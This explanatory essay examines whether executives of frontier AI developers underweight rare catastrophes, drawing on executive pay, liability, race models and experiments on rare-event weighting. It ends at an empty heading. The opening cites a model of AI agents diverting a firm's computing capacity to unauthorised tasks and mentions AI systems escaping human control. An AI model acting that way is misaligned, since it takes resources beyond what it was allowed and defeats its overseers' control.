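# Do executives underweight rare AI catastrophes? Time horizons, pay and the judgement of small probabilities

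## What it means to underweight a rare catastrophe

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Misalignment can be little more than a commercial nuisance. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), for example, presents an economic model of AI agents that divert part of a firm's computing capacity to a task the owner never authorised. Many AI researchers also fear that highly capable systems could slip out of human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. The people who run frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, would suffer along with everyone else, so one might expect them to guard against such a catastrophe without being forced to.

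That expectation has a commercial form and a personal one. In its commercial form, the forum post *Why I expect successful narrow alignment* argues that economic incentives push towards alignment, because a powerful system that does not reliably do what its user wants is not worth much. A critic of the post accepts this only for the short run, since a company has reason to build an AI it can harness for profit now, which is a weaker requirement than building one that stays under control as it grows more capable. The same disagreement appears in policy debates. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said market forces can manage the risks. *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe* (Martin, 2026) reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed self-regulation while calling people's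 fears justified. Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* takes the opposing view.

The simpler, personal form of the argument is that executives do not want to die, so they will not build something that might kill them. To judge whether it works, we need to know how executives are paid and what it would mean for them to weigh the risk wrongly.

### Pay, time horizons and tail risks

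Much of an executive's pay comes as equity compensation, meaning shares or rights to shares. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. If that price is $100 and the share rises to $150, the option is worth $50. If the share falls to $20, the holder leaves the option unused and it is worth zero, the least it can be worth. Shares and options usually vest, or become the holder's own, in stages after the company grants them.

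A person's time horizon is how far ahead the consequences of a decision still matter to them. A four-year vesting schedule rewards executives for whatever raises the share price within those four years, though their own horizons may be longer, since a founder may hold shares for decades and people care about their children. This reward matters most for a tail risk, an outcome that is improbable in any one year but very harmful if it happens. In most years the outcome does not happen, and the awards vest exactly as they would if the risk did not exist.

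### A benchmark, and whose costs go into it

To underweight an outcome is to give it less influence on a decision than its probability times the resulting losses would justify. This definition leaves open whose losses to count.

In an invented example, a company worth $500 billion could adopt a safety measure that costs it $10 billion, mostly through delay, and lowers the chance of a catastrophe killing everyone by one percentage point. The catastrophe would cost shareholders their $500 billion, so the measure saves them $5 billion in expectation. That is less than it costs, so they should decline it if they consider only their investment. An executive who owns 1% of the company bears $100 million of the cost and saves $50 million in expected share value, but also gains a lower chance of dying.

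*Who aligns the alignment researchers* estimates the personal cost of a catastrophe from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. At $6.5 million per life, a 20% chance of dying through misalignment costs the average person $1.3 million, and one percentage point of risk is worth $65,000. A rich executive would surely pay more than the average person, and a figure inferred from tiny risks may not apply to large ones. But even if one percentage point were worth a hundred times as much, or $6.5 million, this executive's answer would not change.

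If everyone is counted, one percentage point of risk to about eight billion lives is 80 million expected deaths, which the measure prevents at $125 each. Turning it down is then a gross error. Judged by their own interests, the executive and the shareholders have made no mistake, but their calculations leave out nearly all of the loss.

Economists call a cost that falls on people other than those who decide an externality. Kolt (2024) argues against relying on markets here because organisations building AI do not bear the costs of diffuse harm to society. Smaller disasters can also leave other people with the costs. A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay for the full harm it causes, and an article in Lawfare points out that the victims then absorb the shortfall. It is less clear how far this applies to the largest developers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*,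 finds little evidence that they are judgment-proof in the traditional sense and puts more blame on competition and psychology. If a catastrophe destroyed the courts, no company could be made to pay, whatever its assets.

Better information would not close the gap either, as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* helps to show. The model concerns when to switch on a superintelligent system that might destroy humanity but would, if it worked, protect humanity from other dangers. Call the risk of switching it on *p*. Safety work shrinks *p* at a rate *r* each year, while other dangers threaten extinction at a rate *λ*. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in *p*, which is *rp*, exceeds the yearly loss from other dangers, *λ*(1 − *p*). The two balance at

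*p* = *λ* / (*λ* + *r*).

With *r* at 10% and *λ* at 0.1%, humanity should wait until the risk falls to about 1%. But people who care only about their own survival will replace *λ* with their own chance of dying. For someone aged about sixty, that might be 1% a year, which raises the acceptable risk to about 9%, even though both parties agree on every fact about the AI system.

"Everyone" could mean only people alive today or include future generations. Andrew Leigh, in a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), counts extinction as the loss of all future welfare, so even a small probability of it matters a great deal. Counting only people alive today gives a smaller loss, but one still far larger than any executive's private stake.

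Another weakness of the benchmark is that nobody can measure the probability. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites economists, including Martin Weitzman, who argue that ordinary expected-value calculations break down under deep uncertainty about catastrophe and that strong precaution is warranted. So "probability times cost" is best treated as a rough standard for spotting large errors.

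The philosopher Huw Price applies to AI the principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Suppose a company reasonably ignores a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million, which is an expected loss of $1,000. By the same measure, it could ignore a possible loss of $1 billion only if the probability were no more than one in a million. "It's very unlikely" is therefore never a complete reason for setting a risk aside, because the answer depends on how unlikely the loss is and how large it would be. The principle does not settle what to do about a risk that is too big to ignore, since precautions also have costs.

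### Two meanings of "probability neglect"

Writers use this phrase for two opposite errors. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is mainly about overreaction. When a bad outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on it and neglect how unlikely it is. For example, Americans who accepted that the statistical risk was tiny still refused to fly after a suspicious plane crash. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports an experiment in which people wanted the same payment to face a painful electric shock whether the chance of the shock was 1% or 100%.

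In discussions of AI the phrase often means the reverse, treating a small probability as if it were zero. This use has some basis in Sunstein's original essay, where he notes that people also behave as if certain real risks did not exist. He cites experiments in which people pay almost nothing to insure against risks below some threshold of probability, and far more than the expected loss for risks above it. In both cases people respond too little to the size of the probability, and whether they overreact or ignore the risk depends on whether it has caught their attention.

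So we can't predict from probability neglect alone whether executives will spend too much or too little on safety. An executive preoccupied with a vivid scenario might overspend, and one who has never considered the danger will spend nothing. There is some reason to expect the second response to the risk of extinction. Sunstein observes in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that people protect themselves more readily when reminded of cases in which things went wrong, and there is no previous human extinction to remind them of.

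Rounding a small risk down to zero is sometimes sensible, which makes the habit harder to break. Sunstein accepts that a person may sensibly disregard a risk of one in 500,000. But if 200 million people face that risk, the expected toll is 400 deaths, and a regulator ought to care. The head of a frontier developer, like the regulator, makes decisions about risks to many people, but has a private individual's instincts about small probabilities.

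All this assumes that the catastrophe is rare, which many people in the field deny. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Some leaders of AI companies have also named probabilities above 10%. That chance is not negligible, but it can look small over the time someone holds a job. Spread evenly over twenty years, 10% comes to about half a percent a year, so an executive who accepted the figure would have a 98% chance of reaching the end of a four-year vesting period unharmed. The even spread is a generous assumption, because the danger might well be concentrated in the few years when systems first surpass human abilities. An executive who sincerely gives a figure like 10% is not rounding the risk to zero, so if that executive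 still skimps on safety, there must be another cause.

### Four explanations for the same decision

Suppose an executive turns down a safety measure that the benchmark for everyone would require. At least four things could be going on.

An executive with a **short horizon** believes in the danger but expects it to arrive after the shares have vested and someone else has the job. Trout quotes the sociologist John Downer on why this is common in dangerous industries: managers hold their positions for a few years, investors watch quarterly earnings, and it is hard to hold anyone accountable for preventing a very rare accident. A test would change when the shares vest or when the executive leaves, while keeping the executive's beliefs and share of the loss the same. If executives become more careful when vesting takes longer, or less careful as their departure nears, a short horizon explains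 part of their behaviour. It explains little about someone who expects dangerous systems within two years and still presses on.

**Losses that fall on others.** An executive may be patient and well informed but bear little of the loss personally. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives the example of a person who must either deploy the largest model yet or try to call it off. They think there is a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. They care a great deal about humanity's future, but not ten times as much as they care about their career. To them, the expected loss from deploying is therefore less than a tenth of a career. Calling it off would badly damage their career, so they deploy. If they also think a rival would deploy the same thing anyway, they will expect refusing to prevent even less harm.

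Evidence for this explanation would include executives taking more care when liability law makes their company pay for more of the harm, even though nobody has revised any estimate of the risk. It would also include executives welcoming a rule that binds all developers while refusing to act alone. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* warns that competitive pressure could lead AI companies to under-invest in safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that the risk of losing users' trust may discourage companies from releasing risky models, but that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are lacking. Reputation also works best where harm is quick and traceable, and the report's second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) singles out diffuse, delayed and hard-to-trace harms as the ones where company incentives may fall short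 of what society needs.

One way to underweight a catastrophe is to **misjudge its probability**. The executive then declines a safety measure that they would pay for if they saw the risk correctly. Trout distinguishes two such errors. Optimists know the average risk but believe their own is lower, while myopic people underestimate the average. Asking executives what they believe will not settle whether they misjudge the risk, because those with a product to sell have reasons to sound calm.

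*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested whether mid-level managers in the mortgage-securities business foresaw the 2008 financial crisis. It looked at the homes they bought and sold for themselves. Managers who expected a crash should have avoided adding to their own exposure to house prices, whatever their bonuses encouraged them to do at work. On the whole, the managers added to it, which suggests that they did not see the crash coming. The method works poorly for AI because there is almost nothing an executive can buy or sell that would pay off after human extinction. A more practical test is whether executives change what they do when new evidence of danger appears but their pay stays the same.

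**A considered belief that going ahead is better.** In this case the executive has given the catastrophe its full weight and thinks that something else outweighs it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the boldest argument of this kind. Suppose people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would conquer ageing and give them 1,400. If launching it carries a risk *x* of killing everyone at once, then launching raises life expectancy whenever

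(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If success brought only 20 extra years, the limit would drop to a third.

These break-even points compare launching with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety improves, the best choice in his model is often to delay, usually by less than ten years, and discounting future years at 3% lengthens the delay. The paper also leaves out future generations, and Bostrom's earlier work showed that counting them can justify very long delays. Olle Häggström, replying in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. But if only the interests of people now living count, an executive who accepts that case is not underweighting anything. The dispute is over whether to use that standard and over the model's inputs, above all the 1,400-year figure.

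A more familiar version of the belief is that a careful company should stay in front because less careful ones would otherwise take its place. Someone who goes ahead only because of rivals is committed to stopping when the rivals verifiably stop. Someone who goes ahead to save lives is committed to accepting a delay for as long as the safety work done in that time is expected to save more lives than are lost by waiting. In either case, the value of their shares should not affect the decision.

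In practice the explanations mix. Cheng and colleagues stress that bad incentives and distorted beliefs can reinforce each other, and an executive with billions at stake has a strong motive to believe the case for going ahead. Public statements are limited evidence of an executive's motives. An executive who asks for a law to restrain all developers, but keeps building in the meantime, could be protecting a fortune or could honestly believe that pausing alone would hand the lead to somebody worse. An offer to compensate the executive for any money lost by pausing would distinguish these motives, because it would remove only the financial reason to continue.

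## What economic models predict for an executive with a large personal stake

An executive can judge a danger accurately, reason correctly and still take more risk than everyone else would accept. Economists have described several ways this can happen, and most of their models long predate the AI industry.

### Harm larger than the company

A company cannot lose more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how this weakens the incentive to prevent accidents. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm will pay only $30,000, so they have no more reason to prevent that accident than one costing $30,000. Shavell also imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the company will plan as if it could cost $100 million.

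In the model, a firm chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, and more care lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*). If an accident would do harm *L*, the best choice for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. A firm whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* can lose only *y*, even if the law makes it liable for all the harm. If it cares only about its average result, it therefore minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. If the nuclear accident would cost $5 billion, a precaution that lowers its probability by one percentage point is worth $50 million to society but only $1 million to the electricity company, which can lose only $100 million. The company may also build a plant that it would not build if it had to bear the whole loss. In general, firms with more to lose take more care, and firms with very little to lose take none.

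The problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it took less than due care. Taking due care removes the firm's liability altogether, so it can be worthwhile even when the firm's assets fall somewhat short of the possible harm. But a court has to know what due care would have been, which is hard with a new technology. Insurance can also help if insurers can see how careful the firm is.

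Fines on individuals have the same limit, because individuals too can lose only what they have. Pommey (2026) models a firm in which one person hires another to prevent accidents. It matters which of them the regulator fines if they might be unable to pay, but not if both can always pay.

### Pay that cannot fall below zero

A stock option creates a similar gap between executives and their own shareholders. For example, an executive may have the right to buy a share at $100 when it trades at $150. A shortcut would raise the share price to $151 with a probability of 99% and destroy the company with a probability of 1%. Shareholders should refuse, because the expected value of a share would fall from $150 to 0.99 × $151, or $149.49. The executive should accept, because the expected value of the option would rise from $50 to 0.99 × $51, or $50.49. Each could gain a dollar, but the shareholder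 could lose $150 and the executive only $50. Economists call the option's payoff convex, because its graph is flat below the $100 purchase price and slopes upwards above it.

*Risk choices and compensation design* studies a similar choice, in which a manager can secretly pick a project with a small chance of a disastrously low payoff and receives some minimum pay whatever happens. Shareholders may still want to keep that minimum. *How Important are Risk-Taking Incentives in Executive Compensation?*, which fits a model of pay to data on 1,707 chief executives, finds that the best contract for shareholders protects the executive from losses when things go badly. Without that protection, a cautious executive might turn down risks that shareholders want.

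Options don't always make executives reckless, though. An executive with many options gains or loses a lot when the share price moves, and so may prefer less risk. Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, calculated the best strategy for a risk-averse manager who holds an option on the assets they control. The manager takes ever more risk, without limit, as the value of those assets approaches zero, but giving the manager more options reduces risk-taking.

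Convexity also matters less as a company succeeds. If the executive's option dates from the company's early days and has a fixed price of $1, it is worth $149 now and an expected $148.50 (0.99 × $150) with the shortcut, so the executive refuses, as a shareholder would. Option convexity is therefore a weak explanation for risk-taking by the founder of a very valuable company. It better explains risk-taking by an executive with recent options or at a company in trouble.

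### Why managers hurry even when investors see through it

Short horizons look easier to explain, since managers who will soon sell their shares want a high price now. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers may sacrifice the future for this year's profit even when rational investors notice and the share price falls as a result.

In Stein's model a manager can raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year, for instance by skipping an investment that outsiders can't observe. Investors see the earnings and use them to forecast later ones. The manager will sell a fraction *π* of their shares at this year's price and keep the rest. Call the amount brought forward *b*, and call what the last dollar of it costs next year *c*′(*b*). The manager keeps bringing earnings forward until

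*c*′(*b*) = [(1 + *r*) / (1 − *π*)] × (1 + *πα*/*r*),

where *r* is the shareholders' discount rate and *α* measures how strongly this year's earnings move investors' forecasts. With *r* at 10% and no plans to sell, the manager stops when an extra dollar today costs $1.10 next year, which is the right place to stop. If the manager means to sell 10% of the shares and *α* is one half, they continue until the last dollar costs $1.83.

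Investors expect managers to inflate earnings and mark down the reported figures accordingly. A manager gains nothing on balance from inflating earnings but would lose by stopping, because investors would mark down honest earnings too and conclude that the company was doing badly. Everyone would be better off if managers could prove that they were not inflating earnings.

Stein expects managers to spare investments that show up clearly in the accounts, such as factories, and to cut ones that look like ordinary running costs. Much safety work probably looks like a running cost, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a month of extra testing was a wise precaution or a sign that the engineers were slow. Stein gives the example of Analog Devices, a semiconductor company that invested in young technology firms. In 1985 a change in accounting rules made it count those firms' losses against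 its own profits. Its new investments in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research spending, which the accounts had always shown, kept growing quickly. One company is weak evidence, but the cut is consistent with Stein's prediction.

For frontier developers, the model has two opposing implications. Managers are under more pressure to inflate current earnings when a company must keep issuing new shares, which acts like a higher *π*. The pressure is weaker at start-ups, whose current earnings reveal little about their future. Stein repeats a joke among analysts of high-tech start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Investors in a loss-making AI company might instead watch its revenue growth or how its latest AI model compares with rivals', which would give managers the same reason to inflate those measures.

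Short-termism hurts shareholders in Stein's model, but Patrick Bolton, José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong argue in *Executive compensation and short-termist behaviour in speculative markets* (2006) that shareholders may want it. In their model, investors disagree about what a company is worth, and limits on betting against shares keep the pessimists from pulling the price down. Suppose two groups of investors will each value a share next year at either $80 or $120, with even odds and independently of each other. A shareholder who could never sell would pay $100. A shareholder who can sell to the other group gets $120 unless both groups value the share at $80, which has a probability of one in four, so the share is worth $110 to them. The extra $10 comes from the chance of finding a more optimistic buyer. Shareholders can then profit from pay that rewards a manager for raising this speculative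 part of the price, even at the expense of the company's long-run value.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2021) report evidence for the theory in *Short-Termist CEO Compensation in Speculative Markets*. If the theory holds for AI companies, a board that faithfully served its current shareholders would make the problem worse.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a company worth $1 trillion can gain $20 billion by skipping some safety work. Skipping it adds one percentage point to the probability of a catastrophe that would wipe out the company and cost other people $5 trillion. The chief executive owns 1.5% of the company, worth $15 billion.

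| Who is deciding | Gain | Expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $20 billion | $60 billion | −$40 billion |
| The company | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion |
| The executive, who keeps the shares | $300 million | $150 million | +$150 million |
| The executive, who sells when half the risk is still to come | $300 million | $75 million | +$225 million |

The company and the executive both want to skip the work because five-sixths of the damage falls on others. Giving the executive more shares would not help. With 15% of the company, they would gain $3 billion from skipping the work and lose $1.5 billion in expectation, so they would want to skip it even more. Making the company liable for the $5 trillion would not help either, because the catastrophe would leave it with nothing to pay.

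The last row assumes that half the added risk falls after the executive has sold their shares. This does not change the decision here, but it could in a closer case. If the gain were $8 billion, the company would refuse the risk. An executive who kept the shares would also refuse, because their $120 million gain would be smaller than their $150 million expected loss, but one who planned to sell would accept, because they would bear only half of that expected loss.

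Selling early helps the executive only if the buyers don't know about the added risk. If they knew, they would pay $75 million less for the shares, and the executive would be no better off than someone who kept them. A short horizon therefore gives the executive a reason to cut safety only if outsiders can't see the cuts, as in Stein's model, or buyers are too optimistic, as in Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong's.

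### An executive who would also die

The table leaves out the strongest reason for expecting executives to be careful. Suppose the catastrophe would kill the executive, who values the rest of their life, apart from the shares, at *V*. Skipping the safety work now costs them $150 million plus 1% of *V*, so they should refuse if

$150 million + 0.01*V* > $300 million,

which means if *V* is more than $15 billion. For the executive who sells early the figure is $22.5 billion, because selling shares gives no protection against dying.

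A very rich executive might value their own life at $15 billion, even though economists usually put the value of an average American life at about $10 million, because money matters less to people the more of it they have. The executive's net gain of $150 million would add 1% to a $15 billion fortune and hardly change how they live. A one-percentage-point risk of death takes away, on average, 1% of everything they have left to live for, and a very rich person might gladly give up $150 million to avoid that.

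How rich they would have to be depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that $10 million is around 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. If the ratio stayed the same for the rich, someone who consumed about $84 million a year would value their life at $15 billion. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cites estimates that a 1% higher income raises the value of life by between 0.5% and 1%. The upper figure gives the same $84 million. The lower one would require consumption of more than $100 billion a year, which is impossible. Jones's own model assumes that extra money loses its value much faster, so a little over $2 million a year would be enough. The estimates are based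 on people with ordinary incomes, so nobody knows which figure is right for a billionaire. A value of $15 billion is plausible for the head of a very large company, but not a safe assumption.

Even an executive who refuses in this example is less careful than society would want. When the possible loss is $6 trillion, the $20 billion gain justifies at most a third of a percentage point of added risk. To accept no more risk than that, the executive would have to value their life at $75 billion. A catastrophe that killed the executive would probably also kill a great many other people, in which case $5 trillion is far too low a figure for the harm to others. If a catastrophe killed people only in another part of the world, the executive's fear of death would not affect the decision.

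Self-interest can also favour developing AI quickly. By Bostrom's reasoning, waiting is risky too for an executive who expects superintelligence to end ageing, because they may die before it arrives. Jones reports from his earlier work that people may accept fairly large existential risks if AI also reduces mortality.

### What selfish people would spend together

Jones asks what selfish people would do if they could decide as a group. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's economic output per head. How much of that it makes sense to spend depends partly on how likely the spending is to reduce the risk.

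The main calculation assumes a 1% risk of extinction that arrives all at once, ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which would bring the risk down to 0.67%. If the initial risk were 0.5%, they should spend 8.3%.

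Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was almost always zero. Roughly, it makes sense to spend nothing when

*ξ* × *T* × *W* < 1.

Here *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years available, and *W* is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main calculation, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If safety spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6, and recommended spending would fall from 15.8% of GDP to zero.

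So the result depends heavily on how much risk each dollar removes, which nobody has measured. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) raises the same question, and fears that suddenly spending $100 billion a year could do more harm than good. Jones's model allows for spending that achieves very little, but not for spending that makes the danger worse.

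Lashkari also questions other parts of Jones's analysis. Jones draws on the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a 0.3% mortality risk. Covid deaths and the costs of preventing them were easy to see, but it is less clear what spending to prevent an AI catastrophe would involve. Survey estimates of the risk depend on how the questions are framed. Most proposed safety measures would also change the pace of AI development, so one can't treat them as a separate budget item. And people will learn more about the danger as AI develops, while Jones's model has them decide once, in advance. These objections cast more doubt on the exact percentages than on the broad conclusion that a 1% risk of extinction would justify large spending if that spending were effective.

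That conclusion doesn't apply to a single executive. The selfish people in Jones's model all pay, and each benefits from the others' payments. Someone who paid alone would bear the full cost, while nearly all the benefit would go to other people. Jones therefore expects the outcome to be inefficient if governments leave AI developers to themselves.

### If someone else would do it anyway

All these calculations assume that the executive's choice changes the risk. Suppose the executive values their life at $30 billion. Skipping the safety work then has an expected cost of $450 million, including the shares, against a gain of $300 million, so they do the work. But if there is a 50% chance that a rival will create the same danger whatever the executive does, skipping the work adds only half a percentage point to the risk. The expected cost falls to $225 million, and they skip it. At this value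 of life, the executive skips the work whenever the chance of a rival creating the danger is above one in three.

This can happen even without a rival company. AI Impacts imagines a person who can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or an AI lawyer for $100. The person believes that handing money and influence to AI systems is slowly disempowering humanity, and cares about that, but chooses the AI lawyer because their own case makes hardly any difference. Millions of customers could reason the same way.

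"They will do it anyway" is a good argument only if the risk from a rival's system would replace the risk from the executive's own. If two companies build separate systems, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is nearly 2%, and an executive who holds back removes almost a full percentage point. The argument does work if only the winner's system will ever be switched on, or if every system is safe up to some unknown level of capability and a rival is about to pass that level.

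Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models this last case. Each player chooses how much to restrict its technology. Fewer restrictions improve its chance of winning, but catastrophe strikes everyone if the least restricted technology passes an unknown threshold. A player who is more careful than the least careful one gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level of restriction. How low that level can be depends only on the player who values victory most. If a small lead is nearly certain to decide the contest, everyone drops all restrictions, even if they value winning far less than surviving.

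In Polborn's model, adding players beyond two increases safety by weakening the incentive to loosen restrictions. That incentive depends partly on (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players. This term is 0.25 for two players and 0.09 for ten, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins when there are more players. A single developer would be safer still.

A newer model, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), gives a different answer. Firms in this model divide limited resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely when AGI arrives. The two models differ on the effect of more competitors because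 they describe the race differently, so neither supports a general rule that more competition is safer or more dangerous. In both models, a firm with a rival takes risks that it would not take alone.

The 2026 model predicts that, above a certain number of firms, companies will race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose that AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 300, and otherwise brings the winner 100. Winning the race is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −20, so any firm would prevent AGI if it could. But if a rival is going to build it regardless, a firm that stays out has an expected loss of 90, which is worse than winning. Tan's *The Suicide Region* applies similar reasoning to the United States and China, which have sped up their AI investment while acknowledging the danger.

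This could explain why some heads of AI companies ask for regulation while investing billions to go faster. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, Bueno de Mesquita thinks companies may want common rules because these ease the pressure to match their rivals. A company that could credibly commit to moving slowly would also lead its competitors to slow down. Extra computing power or money always makes AGI arrive sooner. With few firms, it can still reduce the risk because developers put some of it into safety, but past the critical number of firms it increases the risk.

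In a paper introduced by the forum post *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author argue that racing is usually not in a developer's or a country's own interest. They think defenders of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits of winning and overlook the alternatives. In the example above, a firm that could negotiate a halt would get zero, which is better than −20.

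### When competition improves safety

Competition can make companies more careful about harms that they bear themselves. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one provider of a language model and several businesses that build on it, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from the others. Because much of its gain comes from its rivals' lost sales, competing agencies invest more in safety than they would to maximise their combined profits.

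Tsoy does not extend this result to catastrophic risks, and the mechanism would not work for them. It depends on accidents that hurt the careless firm but leave its competitors able to profit, and a catastrophe on the scale of the earlier examples would hurt every firm.

Even for ordinary accidents, competition has mixed effects in Tsoy's model. It can cut profits so far that businesses have less reason to invest in anything, including safety. The provider of the underlying AI model may also invest too little, because its safety work benefits every business that uses the model, but it must bargain with each of them over fees and recovers only part of the work's value. A legal minimum standard for the provider's model would raise total investment in safety or leave it unchanged, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

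## Experiments on how people weigh rare events

The executives in these models know the odds and multiply them correctly by the losses. Psychologists and economists have tested for decades whether real people do the same, mostly with small gambles, and the results depend on how people learn about a risk. People tend to act as if a 10% chance of a loss were higher than 10% when they read the odds, but lower when they have to discover the odds for themselves.

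### When people read the odds

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the first tendency in 1979 as part of prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice. The theory replaces each probability with a decision weight, which measures how much an outcome influences people's choices. Decision weights are separate from beliefs, so someone can know that a loss has a 10% chance and still choose as if the chance were 17%.

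In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula for these weights to people's choices. For a loss with probability *p*, the weight is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ),

where ^ marks a power and γ is about 0.69. If γ were 1, every weight would equal the probability. At 0.69, the weights are too high for rare losses and too low for likely ones.

| Stated probability of the loss | Decision weight |
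|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 77% |

Consider a choice between losing $3 for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing $32. The gamble costs $3.20 on average. With a weight of 17% it counts as a loss of about $5.40, so paying the $3 looks much better. (Prospect theory also assumes that people feel each extra dollar of loss a little less than the one before. That narrows the difference here but doesn't reverse the choice.)

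By this reasoning, an executive who reads that a catastrophe has a 1% chance would be too cautious. But the formula is unreliable for very small probabilities, and Kahneman and Tversky themselves warned that people may either give a highly unlikely event too much weight or ignore it.

### When people discover the odds for themselves

People are rarely told the odds when they make decisions. For *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 students at the Technion, a university in Israel, to choose between pairs of gambles. Half read the odds. The others saw two buttons on a screen, and each click showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. They could click for free as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

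One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Among the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who clicked. Across the experiment's six pairs of gambles, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if the students who clicked underweighted the rare outcome.

Part of the reason is that they stopped early, typically after 15 clicks across the two buttons. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% outcome has a 48% chance of never seeing it. Small samples can also mislead people who do see the rare outcome. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from that gamble, they should see the outcome twice on average, but 392 will see it less often than that and 323 more often. In the experiment, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds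 implied, which greatly affected their choices. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw fewer losses than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw at least as many as expected.

The students also relied more on their recent draws. The second half of a student's draws correctly predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. A rare outcome is usually missing from the last few draws, so even someone who has seen it can come to give it less weight.

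In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig pooled experiments with more than 6,000 participants. The gap between people who read the odds and people who learned them by sampling averaged 9.7 points, far smaller than in the original experiment. It was about 20 points when one option was safe and almost vanished when both were risky. In choices that included a safe option, the gap also grew as the rare outcome became rarer. Paying for a precaution is more like choosing a safe option than choosing between two gambles, so the 20-point figure is probably more relevant here.

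Wulff and colleagues conclude that small samples are the largest cause of the gap. In 36% of trials, the participant never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. But small samples can't be the only cause, because a gap averaging 14.8 points (range 3.5 to 26.1) remained in experiments that reduced or removed sampling error, for instance by making everyone draw 100 times. Subtracting 14.8 from 20 would not give the share due to small samples, because the two figures come from different sets of experiments. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) describe a dispute over whether sampling error explains the whole gap, and argue that it doesn't.

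If people underweight rare events only because they haven't seen them often enough, telling them the true odds should solve the problem. Some experiments have tested this by giving people both the odds and repeated experience. Participants who choose between a certain loss of 1 and a one-in-20 chance of losing 20 at first prefer the certain loss, as prospect theory would suggest. After seeing the results of fewer than five rounds, they switch to the gamble. They still know the odds, but they seem to give more weight to a few rounds without a large loss.

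### Paying nothing or far too much

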